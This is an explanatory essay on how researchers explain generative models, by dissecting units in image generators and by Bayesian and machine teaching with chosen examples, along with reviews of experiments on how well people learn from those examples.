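# Explaining Generative Models to People by Teaching and by Dissecting Their Units

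## Generative models and two ways to explain them

A generative model is a computer model that has learned to produce new data resembling the data it trained on. For example, a model trained on millions of photographs of kitchens can produce new pictures of kitchens, and one trained on a very large amount of text can produce new text. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers only to increase that resemblance. The model uses these numbers to compute convincing output, and nobody needs to know what any of them stand for. This is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the model or is responsible for it.

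Researchers have explained generative models in two ways, by teaching and by dissection. In teaching, they show people chosen examples of a model's behaviour until those people can predict what it will do. In dissection, they look for parts inside the model that are associated with things people have names for, such as trees or doors, and switch those parts off and on to see how the output changes.

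### Topics and documents

Topic models are about the simplest generative models in practical use, and unusually, a person can read their parts directly. *Probabilistic topic models* (Blei, 2012) explains the basic version, in which a topic is a vocabulary with a probability for each word. In Blei's illustration, a genetics topic gives "gene" a probability of 0.04 and "dna" 0.02. To produce a document, the model first draws a random mixture of topics, say 60% genetics and 40% data analysis. Then, for each word, it draws a topic from that mixture and a word from that topic. The chance that a given word in this document is "gene" is 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024, plus a small contribution from the data-analysis topic. The model ignores word order, so its output is a bag of words and not a readable article, but it has roughly the right words in the right proportions, which is enough for sorting an archive.

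Given the documents, a learning algorithm looks for the topics and mixtures that probably produced them. Blei fitted a model with 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. The top words in one topic were "human", "genome" and "dna", and in another they were "computer", "models" and "information", although the algorithm had no information about the articles' subjects.

Running a recipe backwards is a job for Bayes' theorem, and the teaching method depends on the same theorem, so its three terms are worth having straight. The prior is how probable an explanation was before the evidence came in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. The posterior is how probable the explanation is afterwards. Suppose an article is 30% genetics and 70% computing, and the word "sequence" turns up in it. Suppose also that the genetics topic gives "sequence"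 a probability of 0.01 and the computing topic 0.002. The prior that the word came from genetics is 0.3, the two likelihoods are 0.01 and 0.002, and the posterior is

(0.3 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.002) = 0.003 / 0.0044 ≈ 0.68.

A single word has raised the probability from well under a half to about two in three. The denominator adds up every way the evidence could have arisen. This sum is easy with one word and two topics. For a whole collection, it covers every possible assignment of words to topics, and Blei notes that the number of terms grows exponentially, so software can only approximate the sum.

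### One picture, layer by layer

An image generator G does a comparable job, but its parts are much harder to interpret. It turns a latent vector z, a list of randomly drawn numbers, into an image x = G(z), and a different z gives a different image.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, took apart a generator that had trained on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens. Its latent vector has 512 numbers. Between that vector and the finished picture lie 15 layers, each a stage of arithmetic that takes in the numbers from the stage before and hands on new ones. The first layer turns the 512 numbers into 512 small grids, each four cells by four. A unit is one channel of a layer, and its feature map is the grid of values it puts out. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a region of the eventual picture, and the value in the cell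 is how active the unit is there. Further on, the grids get finer and eventually fewer:

| Stage | Units | Feature map of each unit | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | – | – | 512 |
| Layer 1 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 8,192 |
| Layer 4 | 512 | 8 × 8 | 32,768 |
| Layer 5 | 512 | 16 × 16 | 131,072 |
| Layer 14 | 32 | 256 × 256 | 2,097,152 |
| Layer 15 (the image) | 3 colour channels | 256 × 256 | 196,608 |

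In layer 5, one cell stands for a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels. Unit 381 of this generator is active in the patches where lampshades will be, and it is part of the computation that draws them. Bau and colleagues point out that the unit has nothing to detect yet, because it is active before the image exists. In an image classifier, a network that takes a picture and returns a label, the image exists before the units become active.

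We can split the generator at any layer into h, the layers before the split, and f, the layers after it. If r is the set of all feature maps at the split, then r = h(z) and x = f(r). Because f receives only r, everything visible in the picture must already be in r in some form. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, describe the open question as how r encodes this information. The trees in a picture might depend on a few units, or on a faint pattern across all 512.

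What the units match varies with the layer's depth. In a living-room generator, the same paper found almost nothing recognisable in the first layer, apart from two units that tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, as judged by the overlap between a unit's active region and the object's outline. From layer 10 on, the units matched materials, edges and colours.

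### GANs, diffusion models and language models

Both of these generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) sets up training as a game between two networks. The discriminator receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. It learns to make this estimate accurate, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones. No one labels anything during training, so it is surprising to find units for lampshades in the generator.

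Diffusion models have since become the basis of state-of-the-art generators of images, audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026). A fixed procedure gradually turns data into noise. Each step shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds a little random noise. With a noise setting of 0.02, for example, it multiplies the value by √0.98, or about 0.99, and adds noise with a variance of 0.02. After enough steps only noise remains. A network then learns to reverse the process one step at a time, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes as solving many small denoising problems. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs all the denoising steps. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) contrasts this trajectory with the single decoding step of earlier models. The difference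 complicates dissection, because a unit in a diffusion model has a feature map for every step, while a unit in a GAN has only one per picture.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because there is no image, the activity of the network's units varies from token to token instead of from place to place.

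### Three things "understanding" can mean

Someone who claims to understand a model may mean that they can predict its output. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) use this sense in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They show people a picture, ask which of two labels a classifier will give it, and count how often the person's answer agrees with the classifier's. The label does not have to be correct, so a person who recognises barns easily can still do badly at guessing when the classifier will mistake a barn for a flagpole. Nobody can say which image of a kitchen a generator will produce from a random latent vector, so predicting a generator has to mean knowing what it produces often, rarely and never, or what it will do with a particular prompt.

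Or they may mean that they know which internal part causes what. This is a stronger claim than knowing which parts are active when something appears, because a unit could be active wherever trees appear in a thousand pictures and still contribute nothing to drawing them. Researchers can test whether it contributes by forcing the unit to zero and checking whether the trees disappear.

The remaining sense is the practical ability to change the output on purpose. In 2020, Bau and colleagues built a painting program in which the user picks "dome" instead of a colour and brushes it onto a church. The program switches on 20 units at that spot, and the generator produces the pixels.

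A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Anyone who has looked through a few hundred generated images of churches can correctly predict that doors appear on buildings and never in the sky, without having heard of a unit. Conversely, Bau and colleagues could add doors to generated buildings in 2018 by forcing units on, but they could not add one to the sky, and they ended their paper by asking why.

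Teaching aims to help people predict what a model will generate. It requires a good guess about how people draw conclusions from examples, but it can be done without looking inside the model. Dissection aims to find which units cause which parts of the output, and if it finds the right ones, people can use them to control what the model generates. Learning what unit 381 does may not make a person any better at predicting the kitchens a model will generate, and finding out would take an experiment with people.

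Both approaches have used longer lists of criteria for judging explanations. Yang and Shafto, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, want to test whether an explanation helps users predict what the model will do, understand why, know when it will fail, trust it and correct it. Trust seems unlike the other criteria, since a person can trust a model for bad reasons.

### Where the two methods come from

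Teaching by example began as a theory about people. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) observed in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* that most models of learning treat examples as if they arrived by chance, whereas a teacher picks them. How an example is chosen changes its likelihood. Suppose a room has 20 objects, of which two are cats and three are other animals. Someone points at a cat and says an unfamiliar word that might mean "cat" or "animal". If the speaker chose an object at random and then reported truthfully that the word applies, the probability of choosing that cat was 1/20 under either meaning, so the learner has no reason to prefer one. If the speaker chose at random among the things the word covers, the probability was 1/2 under "cat" and 1/5 under "animal", which favours "cat". A teacher goes further and chooses whatever will best rule out the wrong meaning,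 so someone teaching "animal" would not point at two cats.

A learner who knows that a teacher chose the examples can draw stronger conclusions from them. Shafto and colleagues tested this with teaching games, in which people first chose examples for someone else and then learned from examples chosen for them. Their model fitted the results for concepts based on rules, typical cases and causal structures.

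Researchers applied this approach to machine learning by replacing the teacher with an algorithm and the concept with a trained model. *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) did this with a topic model of film synopses, using a formula that favours the examples most likely to lead a simulated learner to the right topics. For a topic about war, it picked *Apocalypse Now*. Yang and Shafto then proposed the method as a general way to explain models, arguing that data is a language that users and models already share. They say it can be applied to all generative models, by which they mean models that define explicit probabilities for their data, as a topic model does. The method suits GANs less well because a GAN produces images without computing how probable they are. In practice, the method has mostly been used to explain classifiers. The applications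 listed in XAITK's *Bayesian Teaching for XAI* are facial emotions, everyday image categories and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In more recent work on language models, called agentic interpretability, the model itself does the teaching through conversation.

Dissection was also first developed on classifiers. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network that sorted 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without having been given any labels for objects. The researchers removed pieces of each picture one at a time, always choosing the piece that mattered least to the network's answer, and in 87% of the bedrooms the bed was still there at the end. They then showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly and asked what the regions had in common. In every layer,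 around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of their images. The themes were mostly colours and lines in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones.

Asking workers about every unit is slow. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead used images already labelled with objects, parts, materials and colours, and automatically compared each unit's activity with the labels. They liken this to how neuroscientists study what a biological neuron responds to. A year later, much the same group applied the method to GANs, where they could also test how the units affect the picture.

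Both lines of work drew support from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Planning began in 2015 and research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The programme paid to develop both ideas but started neither, since the teaching games and the work on scene classifiers are older. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, lists Rutgers University, which worked on Bayesian teaching, among the 11 development teams. It lists MIT as a member of the team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN. That team was matching neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars so that a system could explain why it identified something as a bicycle.

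Gunning and Aha insist that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps a user, and that this requires experiments with people. Their measures include whether users can predict what a system will do and how to intervene. The Rutgers group ran experiments on whether users can predict what a system will do. In the dissection papers, people mainly checked whether the labels fitted the units and whether images looked better after a repair.

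## Choosing examples that teach a model

Bayesian teaching favours examples that would lead a simulated learner to the right conclusion. These examples can look quite different from a fair sample of what a model does. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the concept of even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit the concept, but a beginner would probably take the first to mean "the number 2". The second rules out many more wrong ideas.

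### The equation

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the probability of choosing an example x to teach a conclusion Θ as

P_T(x|Θ) = P_L(Θ|x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ|x′) P(x′)

The subscripts stand for teacher and learner. The teacher is the algorithm, and the learner is a mathematical stand-in for the user.

- Θ is what the user should come to believe about the target model. It can be as broad as all the model's parameters or as narrow as its output in one case.
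- x is whatever the user will see, either a single example or a set of them.
- P_L(Θ|x) is the learner model. It gives the learner's posterior for Θ after seeing x.
- P(x) is a preference among examples that has nothing to do with what they teach. A designer can use it to favour small sets, or examples that are cheap to make.
- The sum runs over every candidate x′ in the pool, so that the teaching probabilities add up to one.

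The formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, but with the learner's posterior in place of the likelihood. The teacher therefore has to compute that posterior for every candidate in the pool.

Suppose an image generator, given the prompt "a dog", draws a golden retriever 50% of the time, a husky 30% and a pug 20%. The learner is undecided between this target model and a rival model whose figures are 60%, 5% and 35%, and considers them equally probable beforehand. If the learner sees a retriever, the posterior for the target is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.45, since the equal priors cancel. The other two posteriors come out the same way. With equal P(x) for all three pictures, dividing each posterior by their sum, about 1.68, gives the teaching probabilities:

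| Picture | Probability under the target | Probability under the rival | Learner's posterior for the target | Teaching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Husky | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Pug | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The retriever is the target's most typical picture, but showing it leaves the learner slightly further from the truth than showing nothing, because the rival draws retrievers even more often. The rival also draws pugs more often, so a single random output from the target would mislead this learner 70% of the time. Random outputs do work in the long run. Ten pictures in the target's exact proportions (five retrievers, three huskies and two pugs) bring the posterior to 0.97, but two huskies are enough to reach the same value.

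That saving depends on the learner considering only these two models. A real person who saw two huskies might well conclude that the generator draws only huskies. Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of the learner makes explanations unreliable and confusing.

The choice of P(x) also affects which picture the teacher is most likely to show. If the designer makes the retriever three times as probable as each of the other pictures, the teaching probabilities become 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14, and the retriever is now the most likely choice. If P(x) is instead how often the learner would expect each picture before seeing any (0.55, 0.175 and 0.275, the averages of the two models), the teaching probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Those are the target's own frequencies, so teaching is then the same as sampling at random from the target.

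A designer must also decide whether to draw examples according to these probabilities or take the best one. *Showing versus Doing* covers both options by raising the learner's posterior to a power α. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random from the pool, and at α = 1 it uses the probabilities in the table. At α = 2 the husky's probability rises from 0.51 to 0.68, and as α grows without limit the teacher always picks the husky. Most methods take the best example, which avoids computing the sum in the denominator. Yang and colleagues argue that this is fragile because, if the learner model is wrong, a teacher that always takes the best example will make the same mistake every time, whereas one that samples may do better on average. Sampling also produces some examples that are predicted to work less well, so researchers can test that prediction.

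### Teaching topics with documents

In Eaves and Shafto's work on topic models, Θ is the set of topics, x is one or more documents, and the learner is a second topic model. The learner is given the number of topics and roughly how concentrated topics and documents tend to be, but must infer the topics from the documents.

If P(x) is the same for every document, a document's teaching probability is proportional to its probability under the target topics divided by its average probability over all the topics the learner considers possible. This is the same comparison as in the dog example, except that there are now infinitely many alternatives instead of one.

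Both parts of the ratio contain the kind of sum that Blei described, over every possible assignment of words to topics. With T topics and N words, the sum has T^N terms. Three topics and ten words give 3^10 = 59,049 assignments, while 16 topics and a 64-word film synopsis give 16^64, or about 10^77. An ordinary learning algorithm can draw likely assignments without computing the sum, but the teaching algorithm needs the sum's value for every candidate document.

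Importance sampling replaces the full sum with an average over random assignments. Each assignment's weight is its probability under the model divided by the probability of drawing it. In the simplest version, every word gets a topic purely at random. Most of the resulting assignments are very improbable under the model because they scatter related words over unrelated topics, so a few draws get nearly all the weight.

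Sequential importance sampling makes better draws by assigning words to topics one at a time. The first word gets a random topic. For each later word, the program favours topics that are already common in the document and that already contain the same word. The resulting assignments are much more plausible under the model, so their weights are more even.

Effective sample size measures how much this helps. It is the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted set, calculated as the number of draws divided by one plus the variance of the weights. Eaves and Shafto compared sequential sampling with purely random assignment on 512 cases small enough to solve exactly, with three topics and ten words each. For 1,000 draws, the average effective sample size was 890.71 with sequential sampling and 238.50 with random assignment. In larger simulations, about 1,000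 sequential draws were enough to estimate the sum for a 60-word document under 20 topics to within 5%. The number of draws needed rose in proportion to the number of words, and it was higher when each document used only a few topics. This makes it practical to work with synopses, but Eaves and Shafto say that choosing among whole books is still infeasible.

These estimates are enough for scoring existing documents. To produce new documents, the program takes a random walk. It starts with a document, changes a few words and compares the teaching probability of the two versions. It always keeps a new version that scores higher, and it has a 50% chance of keeping one that scores half as high. Over many steps, it visits documents in proportion to their teaching probability, and the denominator of the teaching equation cancels out of every comparison. In pseudo-marginal sampling, the program takes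 the same walk using estimated scores, and it still visits documents in the right proportions if the estimates are off by the same factor on average.

The documents that teach best are again unusual. In a toy model with two topics and three words, a typical document comes almost entirely from one topic, but the teaching algorithm favored documents that lay between the topics because each one gives the learner evidence about both. Eaves and Shafto tested whether this helps by making sets of one to four 20-word documents, some with the teaching algorithm and some by random generation from the target model. They fitted a new topic model to each set and measured how far its topics were from the true ones. The learner recovered the topics more accurately from the teaching documents. This advantage was clearest with one or two documents and had nearly disappeared with four.

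The pattern arises because the target in that test had three topics. Once there are more documents than topics, a random set will probably cover every topic by chance. If a model has more topics, or topics that share fewer words, the method's advantage should last for larger sets of examples. The method is therefore most useful for teaching people about a model that does many different things with only a few examples. Most explanations of a generator would have to be this short, since few people will study hundreds of outputs.

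Eaves and Shafto then used real text, the synopses of 1,000 highly rated films on the Internet Movie Database. After removing common and very rare words, they fitted a 16-topic model to the remaining 41,430 words. They estimated the teaching probability of each synopsis 16 times, using 100,000 draws each time. The best single synopsis for teaching the whole model was *Brokeback Mountain*. At 64 words, it is longer than most and touches on many of the topics, though a large share of its words come from two topics about work and trips with friends or family.

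To teach one topic, the algorithm leaves the other 15 unspecified and considers only whether the learner would infer the target topic. It chose *Apocalypse Now* for the war topic this way. The two synopses with the highest likelihood were *The Celebration* and *Mr. Nobody*, dramas unrelated to war.

For the war topic, however, a method that takes much less computation would have given a similar ranking. Eaves and Shafto also compared word counts to measure how far each synopsis was from the topic. This distance had a correlation of −0.93 with the teaching probability, so the synopses most like the topic were nearly always the ones that taught it best. For the whole model the correlation was weaker, at −0.69. Simulating the learner therefore seems useful mainly when one example has to teach several things at once. Eaves and Shafto suggest using word counts to narrow down the candidates before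 calculating teaching probabilities.

The learner in all of these tests was another topic model, not a person. It had the correct number of topics from the start and compared every word count exactly. A person reading the synopsis of *Brokeback Mountain* would not infer 16 lists of word probabilities from it.

### Machine teaching

Machine teaching treats the choice of examples as an optimisation problem. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, looks for the set of examples D that minimises

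−log p(θ*|D) + effort(D)

where θ* is the truth about the target. The first term is the learner's loss, which shrinks as the learner's posterior for the truth grows. The second term is the cost of teaching with D, such as a fixed price per example. Yang and Shafto describe the main difference from Bayesian teaching as Zhu's deterministic choice of the best set. The two are otherwise very close. If the effort is set to −log P(x), Zhu's best set is exactly the one that Bayesian teaching would choose most often.

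Zhu's Gaussian example has a simple solution. Suppose a model generates trees whose heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 1. The learner knows this variance but expects a mean of 6 metres, with a variance of 1 for that estimate. If each example carries a penalty of 0.1, Zhu's formula gives 1/(2 × 0.1) − 1 = 4 examples. Their heights should average 10 + (10 − 6)/4 = 11 metres. The average must exceed 10 because the learner's prior counts as much as one observation of 6 metres, which makes the new estimate (6 + 4 × 11)/5 = 10 metres. Four trees of 10 metres would have produced an estimate of 9.2 metres.

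All four trees can be exactly 11 metres tall. Zhu calls such a set "alarming" because it contradicts the true variance, but it does not harm a learner who already knows the variance. The best number of examples can also be zero. If the learner is so sure of the 6 metres that the prior variance is below 0.2, examples that take this much effort change its estimate too little to be worthwhile.

When the learner must infer the spread as well as the mean, the examples must vary. For a Gaussian in three dimensions, Zhu's algorithm chose four points at the corners of a tetrahedron whose centre again overshot the true mean. Their combined loss and effort was 1.69, compared with an average of 9.06 for sets of four random points and 1.99 for the best of 100,000 such sets. The smallest set that can teach a Gaussian has one more point than the Gaussian has dimensions. Teaching one with 512 dimensions,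 as many as the kitchen generator's latent vector has, would take at least 513 examples, which is more than anyone would look at carefully.

Another of Zhu's examples teaches how often each kind of thing occurs, which is closer to what a user might want to know about a generator. The true proportions of three kinds are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the learner starts out expecting 60%, 30% and 10%. With no penalty on the number of examples, the algorithm uses 3,215 of them to overwhelm the learner's prior. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, it uses ten: none of the first kind, two of the second and eight of the third. The learner then expects 30%, 25% and 45%. Ten examples in the true proportions (one, three and six) would have led the learner to expect 35%, 30% and 35%.

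The biased set is better for this learner, but anyone who took it as a representative sample would conclude that the first kind never appears. A person auditing a generator may care most about such rare outputs. The overshoot is safe only if the teacher knows the learner's prior beliefs, which Zhu assumes.

Some evidence suggests that people exaggerate in a similar way when they teach. Yang and Shafto describe a simulation of infants learning vowels, in which the learner represents each vowel as a cloud of sounds. Earlier studies had found that adults talking to infants spread their vowels over a wider range, which should make the vowels easier to learn. But some vowels also move closer together or become more variable, which should make them harder to learn. The sounds that Bayesian teaching selected to convey normal adult vowels were consistent with this mixed pattern.

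The effort term can also account for the learner's limitations. The ideal pair of examples for teaching the boundary between two categories lies just either side of it. If the learner cannot tell very similar items apart, Zhu assigns more effort to close pairs, so the best pair lies a little further from the boundary. The formula could include limits on human attention or memory in the same way, if someone measured them first.

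### Why neural teachers need a fixed student

Zhu excludes what computer scientists call collusion, in which a teacher and learner agree on a code beforehand. They could then put the whole answer into a single example, for instance by using its exact numerical value to spell out θ*. The example would be useless to anyone who did not know the code.

Neural networks that train together can develop such a code without anyone intending it. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained a teacher network to pick or generate examples of a concept and a student network to guess the concept from them. Joint training adjusts both networks after each round to reduce the student's errors, but it doesn't tie an example to its ordinary meaning. In their illustration, the teacher could represent "dog" with a picture of a giraffe, and the student would learn to decode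 it.

Their remedy was to train the networks in two stages. They first trained the student alone, on random examples of each concept, then froze it and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. In one task, the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points inside it. A student trained on random points guesses rectangles that contain all the points it receives. The most useful examples for such a student are two opposite corners, and the teacher learned to choose nearly those points. People playing the same game also tend to choose opposite corners. The jointly trained networks also recovered the rectangle from two points, but those points had no clear relation to the rectangle.

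Another task used pictures of shapes that varied in size, colour, outline and border. A good way to teach "red" is to show two shapes that have nothing else in common, such as a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The staged teacher chose such a pair 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random selection and 0% for the jointly trained teacher. For animal categories, the staged teacher always chose two pictures whose narrowest shared category was the target, such as an orangutan and a siamang (a kind of gibbon) to teach "ape". The jointly trained teacher did so at most 20% of the time.

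The student must also stay frozen. When Milli and colleagues first trained the student on random examples and then trained it jointly with the teacher, the teacher's examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training alone. Repeating the two stages did not improve the examples further. One pass through the stages corresponds to a single round of the reasoning in Shafto and colleagues' theory, in which teacher and learner each take account of the other. The student trained in stages does not take account of the teacher, since it treats its examples as random.

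The concepts taught in this work were shapes, lengths and animals, so none of it explains a generative model. It is still relevant to the idea of having one network explain another. If a program trains an explainer and a simulated user together, the simulated user's high accuracy doesn't show that a person could follow the explanation. The simulated user has to be built separately, ideally from data about how people respond to examples. Milli and colleagues took a step towards checking whether people can follow such teaching by testing two of their staged teachers on people, and found small gains over random examples.

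### Examples for image generators

Very little work applies Bayesian teaching or machine teaching to deep image generators. This is difficult partly because GANs do not compute how probable an image is. Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture 14* of their Stanford course, also put diffusion models in this group. However, *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) notes that a computer can evaluate the probability if it can run the generating process backwards exactly. This is possible for one type of diffusion model, the Denoising Diffusion Implicit Model.

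A teacher may need only the probability of each kind of image, not the probability of an exact image. In the dog example, the likelihoods were for breeds, and anyone can estimate those for a GAN by generating 1,000 dogs and counting how many belong to each breed. The method then needs a list of the kinds that matter to users and an estimate of what users expect before the teaching starts.

Recent papers take neither of these steps and mostly choose examples for being typical or varied. PXGen, a method by Huang et al. (2025), explains variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images into short lists of numbers and rebuild them. It searches for training images that represent what the model has learned. *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (2026) links generated MRI scans to representative training scans by matching small image patches. A radiologist can use these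 links to see where a texture may have come from, but will learn less from them about the range of scans the model would produce.

*Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) creates an example instead of selecting one. The method starts a diffusion model from 1,000 different patterns of noise, all with the same prompt. At each step in the first half of the process, it averages the activity of a middle layer of the network across all the runs. It then adjusts each pattern of noise until the activity it produces in that layer is close to the average, before the model takes its next denoising step. The runs converge on nearly the same picture, which is as sharp as a normal output. This took about ten hours per concept on one graphics card.

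For "freedom", the picture was the Statue of Liberty. For "soldier", two versions of Stable Diffusion produced a man, while a version tuned for flat cartoon images produced a female cadet in anime style. For "Italy", every version produced a canal that looked like Venice. Such a picture shows what is typical for the model, and typicality was the wrong criterion in the dog example. How much the picture teaches depends on what the viewer expected. Someone who assumed that a model draws men and women equally often would learn something from the soldier, but many people would learn less from the canal because they would have guessed Venice.

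A single average can hide part of what a model does. The average output for "fan" was an electric fan, and the other meanings appeared only after the program sorted the outputs into groups and averaged each group. The sorting relied on a different network, so the groups depend on how that network measures similarity as well as on the generator's behaviour.

Choosing a set of examples to cover the outputs avoids this problem, and it may be closer to what people do. *What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026) compared several rules for choosing examples. One is to choose the most typical items, which for mammals would be animals like dogs and cats. Another is to choose the items furthest apart, such as bats and whales. A third is to choose the set that best covers the whole collection, measured by adding up each item's similarity to its nearest chosen example. This might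 give otters and elephants. The rules need only a measure of similarity, so they would work for a GAN.

Qiu and colleagues asked 24 adults to choose teaching examples from a set of invented creatures that varied gradually from one extreme to the other. When people could pick only one, they most often chose the creature in the middle (26% of trials), while each extreme got about 12%. With two picks, they most often chose both extremes, and with three, they added the middle. Joint coverage of the range, alone or with a bonus for variety, predicted the choices better than typicality or variety alone. The creatures varied along a single dimension, so they were much simpler than an image generator's outputs, and the experiment did not test whether anyone learned from the examples.

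The most useful picture in the dog example was the husky, because the rival model rarely produced one. Some recent methods look for such differences between two real generators. *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2024) detects groups of similar images that one model produces more often than another. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025) searches for visual attributes that are more common in one model's output, and for the prompts that elicit them. For instance, the model PixArt tends to add wet streets when a prompt mentions loneliness. *PromptSplit* finds the categories of prompts on which two models differ most, and works for text as well as images.

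These methods could supply good teaching examples for someone who knows one generator well and is switching to the other. Most users, though, need examples that show how the model differs from their own mistaken idea of it, and a program can't sample images from that idea without a learner model.

*Machine Teaching with Generative Models for Human Learning* comes closest to combining the two subjects. It uses a generative model to create artificial examples, but these teach scientists how the classes in a dataset differ, not how the generator works.

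### What the method needs

Bayesian teaching needs a pool of examples that a computer can search. The number of possible sets grows very fast with set size. A pool of 1,000 synopses contains 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. Each set requires its own simulation of the learner, so a program can score only a fraction of them and needs a way to find promising sets first.

Yang and Shafto choose their examples from the training data, which suits a classifier. But a generator may never produce anything like the photographs it learned from, so someone has to create a pool of generated images to choose from. Such a pool can easily miss rare behaviour. If a generator makes some disturbing kind of picture once in 10,000 outputs, a pool of 1,000 has less than a one in ten chance of containing one, and no selection method can choose a picture that isn't in the pool.

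The harder requirement is a learner model that resembles the user. For image classes, Rutgers researchers have used a small statistical model that learns each class from three images instead of the full training set. A learner model for a generator would have to include what people expect the generator to produce and how far they generalise from one picture. Yang and colleagues recommend using separate learner models for different groups, such as engineers and doctors, and testing each model on examples that should mislead people as well as on examples that should help. The standard models seem incomplete even for simple material. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), people learned better from examples that other people had chosen than from examples that a teaching model had generated.

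## What people learn from chosen examples

In most tests so far, the learner was another program, but researchers have also taught people. Usually, one group saw examples picked by an algorithm, another group saw ordinary examples, and both predicted what the model would do with new cases. People generally did slightly better with the picked examples, and the size of the gain depended on how closely the simulated learner resembled them.

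### Scenes and faces

Schweinhart, Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Automating the recoding, analysis, and interpretation pipeline using naturalistic visual scenes*, ran the experiments closest to a generative model. People walked through places such as a nature preserve and a house with a camera on their heads, and the researchers kept every 500th frame. They reduced each picture to four numbers measuring how much horizontal, vertical and diagonal structure it contained. A mixture model, which represents each category as a bell-shaped cloud of points, then divided the outdoor pictures into two categories and the indoor pictures into two more. The model can generate a new point by choosing a cloud and drawing from it, but the result is a set of four numbers, not a picture.

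The simulated learner was an infinite Gaussian mixture model, which infers the number of clusters as well as their centres and shapes. In the first experiment, 357 people each saw one pair of pictures, one from each category, and sorted 24 more that lay between the two. Some saw a pair chosen by the teaching algorithm, and others saw the pictures closest to the categories' averages. People who saw the teaching pair sorted indoor scenes more accurately, where the categories overlapped heavily, but the choice of pair made no difference for outdoor scenes, where the categories were further apart.

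The outdoor result leaves out one of the three teaching pairs because people did much worse with it than with the other two. The model had categorized open fields with bodies of water, since their horizontal and vertical structure is similar. Only 30% of the people who saw that pair scored above chance, and they were the ones who also grouped fields with water. The simulated learner had only the four numbers, so it could not predict that most people would see water and grass as different.

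A second experiment, with 285 people, used only the indoor scenes and measured nine regions of each picture separately. This time the researchers compared teaching pairs with the pictures that were most probable under the model. They also tried a topic model, which treated each region as a word. People again sorted more accurately with the teaching pairs. Schweinhart and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mixture model, because the teaching pairs made no difference with the topic model. But their test of whether the benefit depended on the model was not significant (p = 0.34), so this is weak evidence that teaching works for one model and not the other. Yang and Shafto later cited the work as a sign that Bayesian teaching can help untrained users predict a model's behavior. The results support that claim for categories that are hard to tell apart.

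Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, moved on to faces. Their model learned six emotions from 484 photographs of young children, representing each emotion as a distribution around an average face. On each trial, people saw a face next to three examples of "Category A" and three of "Category B", and guessed which category the model would choose. Nobody told them that the categories were emotions. The group that saw the sets of examples with the highest teaching probability agreed with the model 72.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a group that saw random sets and 66.6% for a group that saw the sets with the lowest teaching probability.

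People scored only six percentage points lower with the worst examples than with the best. The gap may be small because the algorithm chose examples to convey each average face, without considering which face people would have to classify or what the other category was. Many of the supposedly unhelpful sets helped both the simulated learner and the people. People also already know a lot about facial expressions, which may have narrowed the gap.

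That knowledge also makes the scores hard to interpret. The model's answer was the true emotion in 78 of the 88 trials that Vong and colleagues analysed. Someone who ignored the model and sorted every face by its real emotion would have matched the model's answers 89% of the time, more often than any of the groups did. An experiment can show whether people understand a model, and not just the pictures, only if it includes many cases where the model is wrong.

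### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

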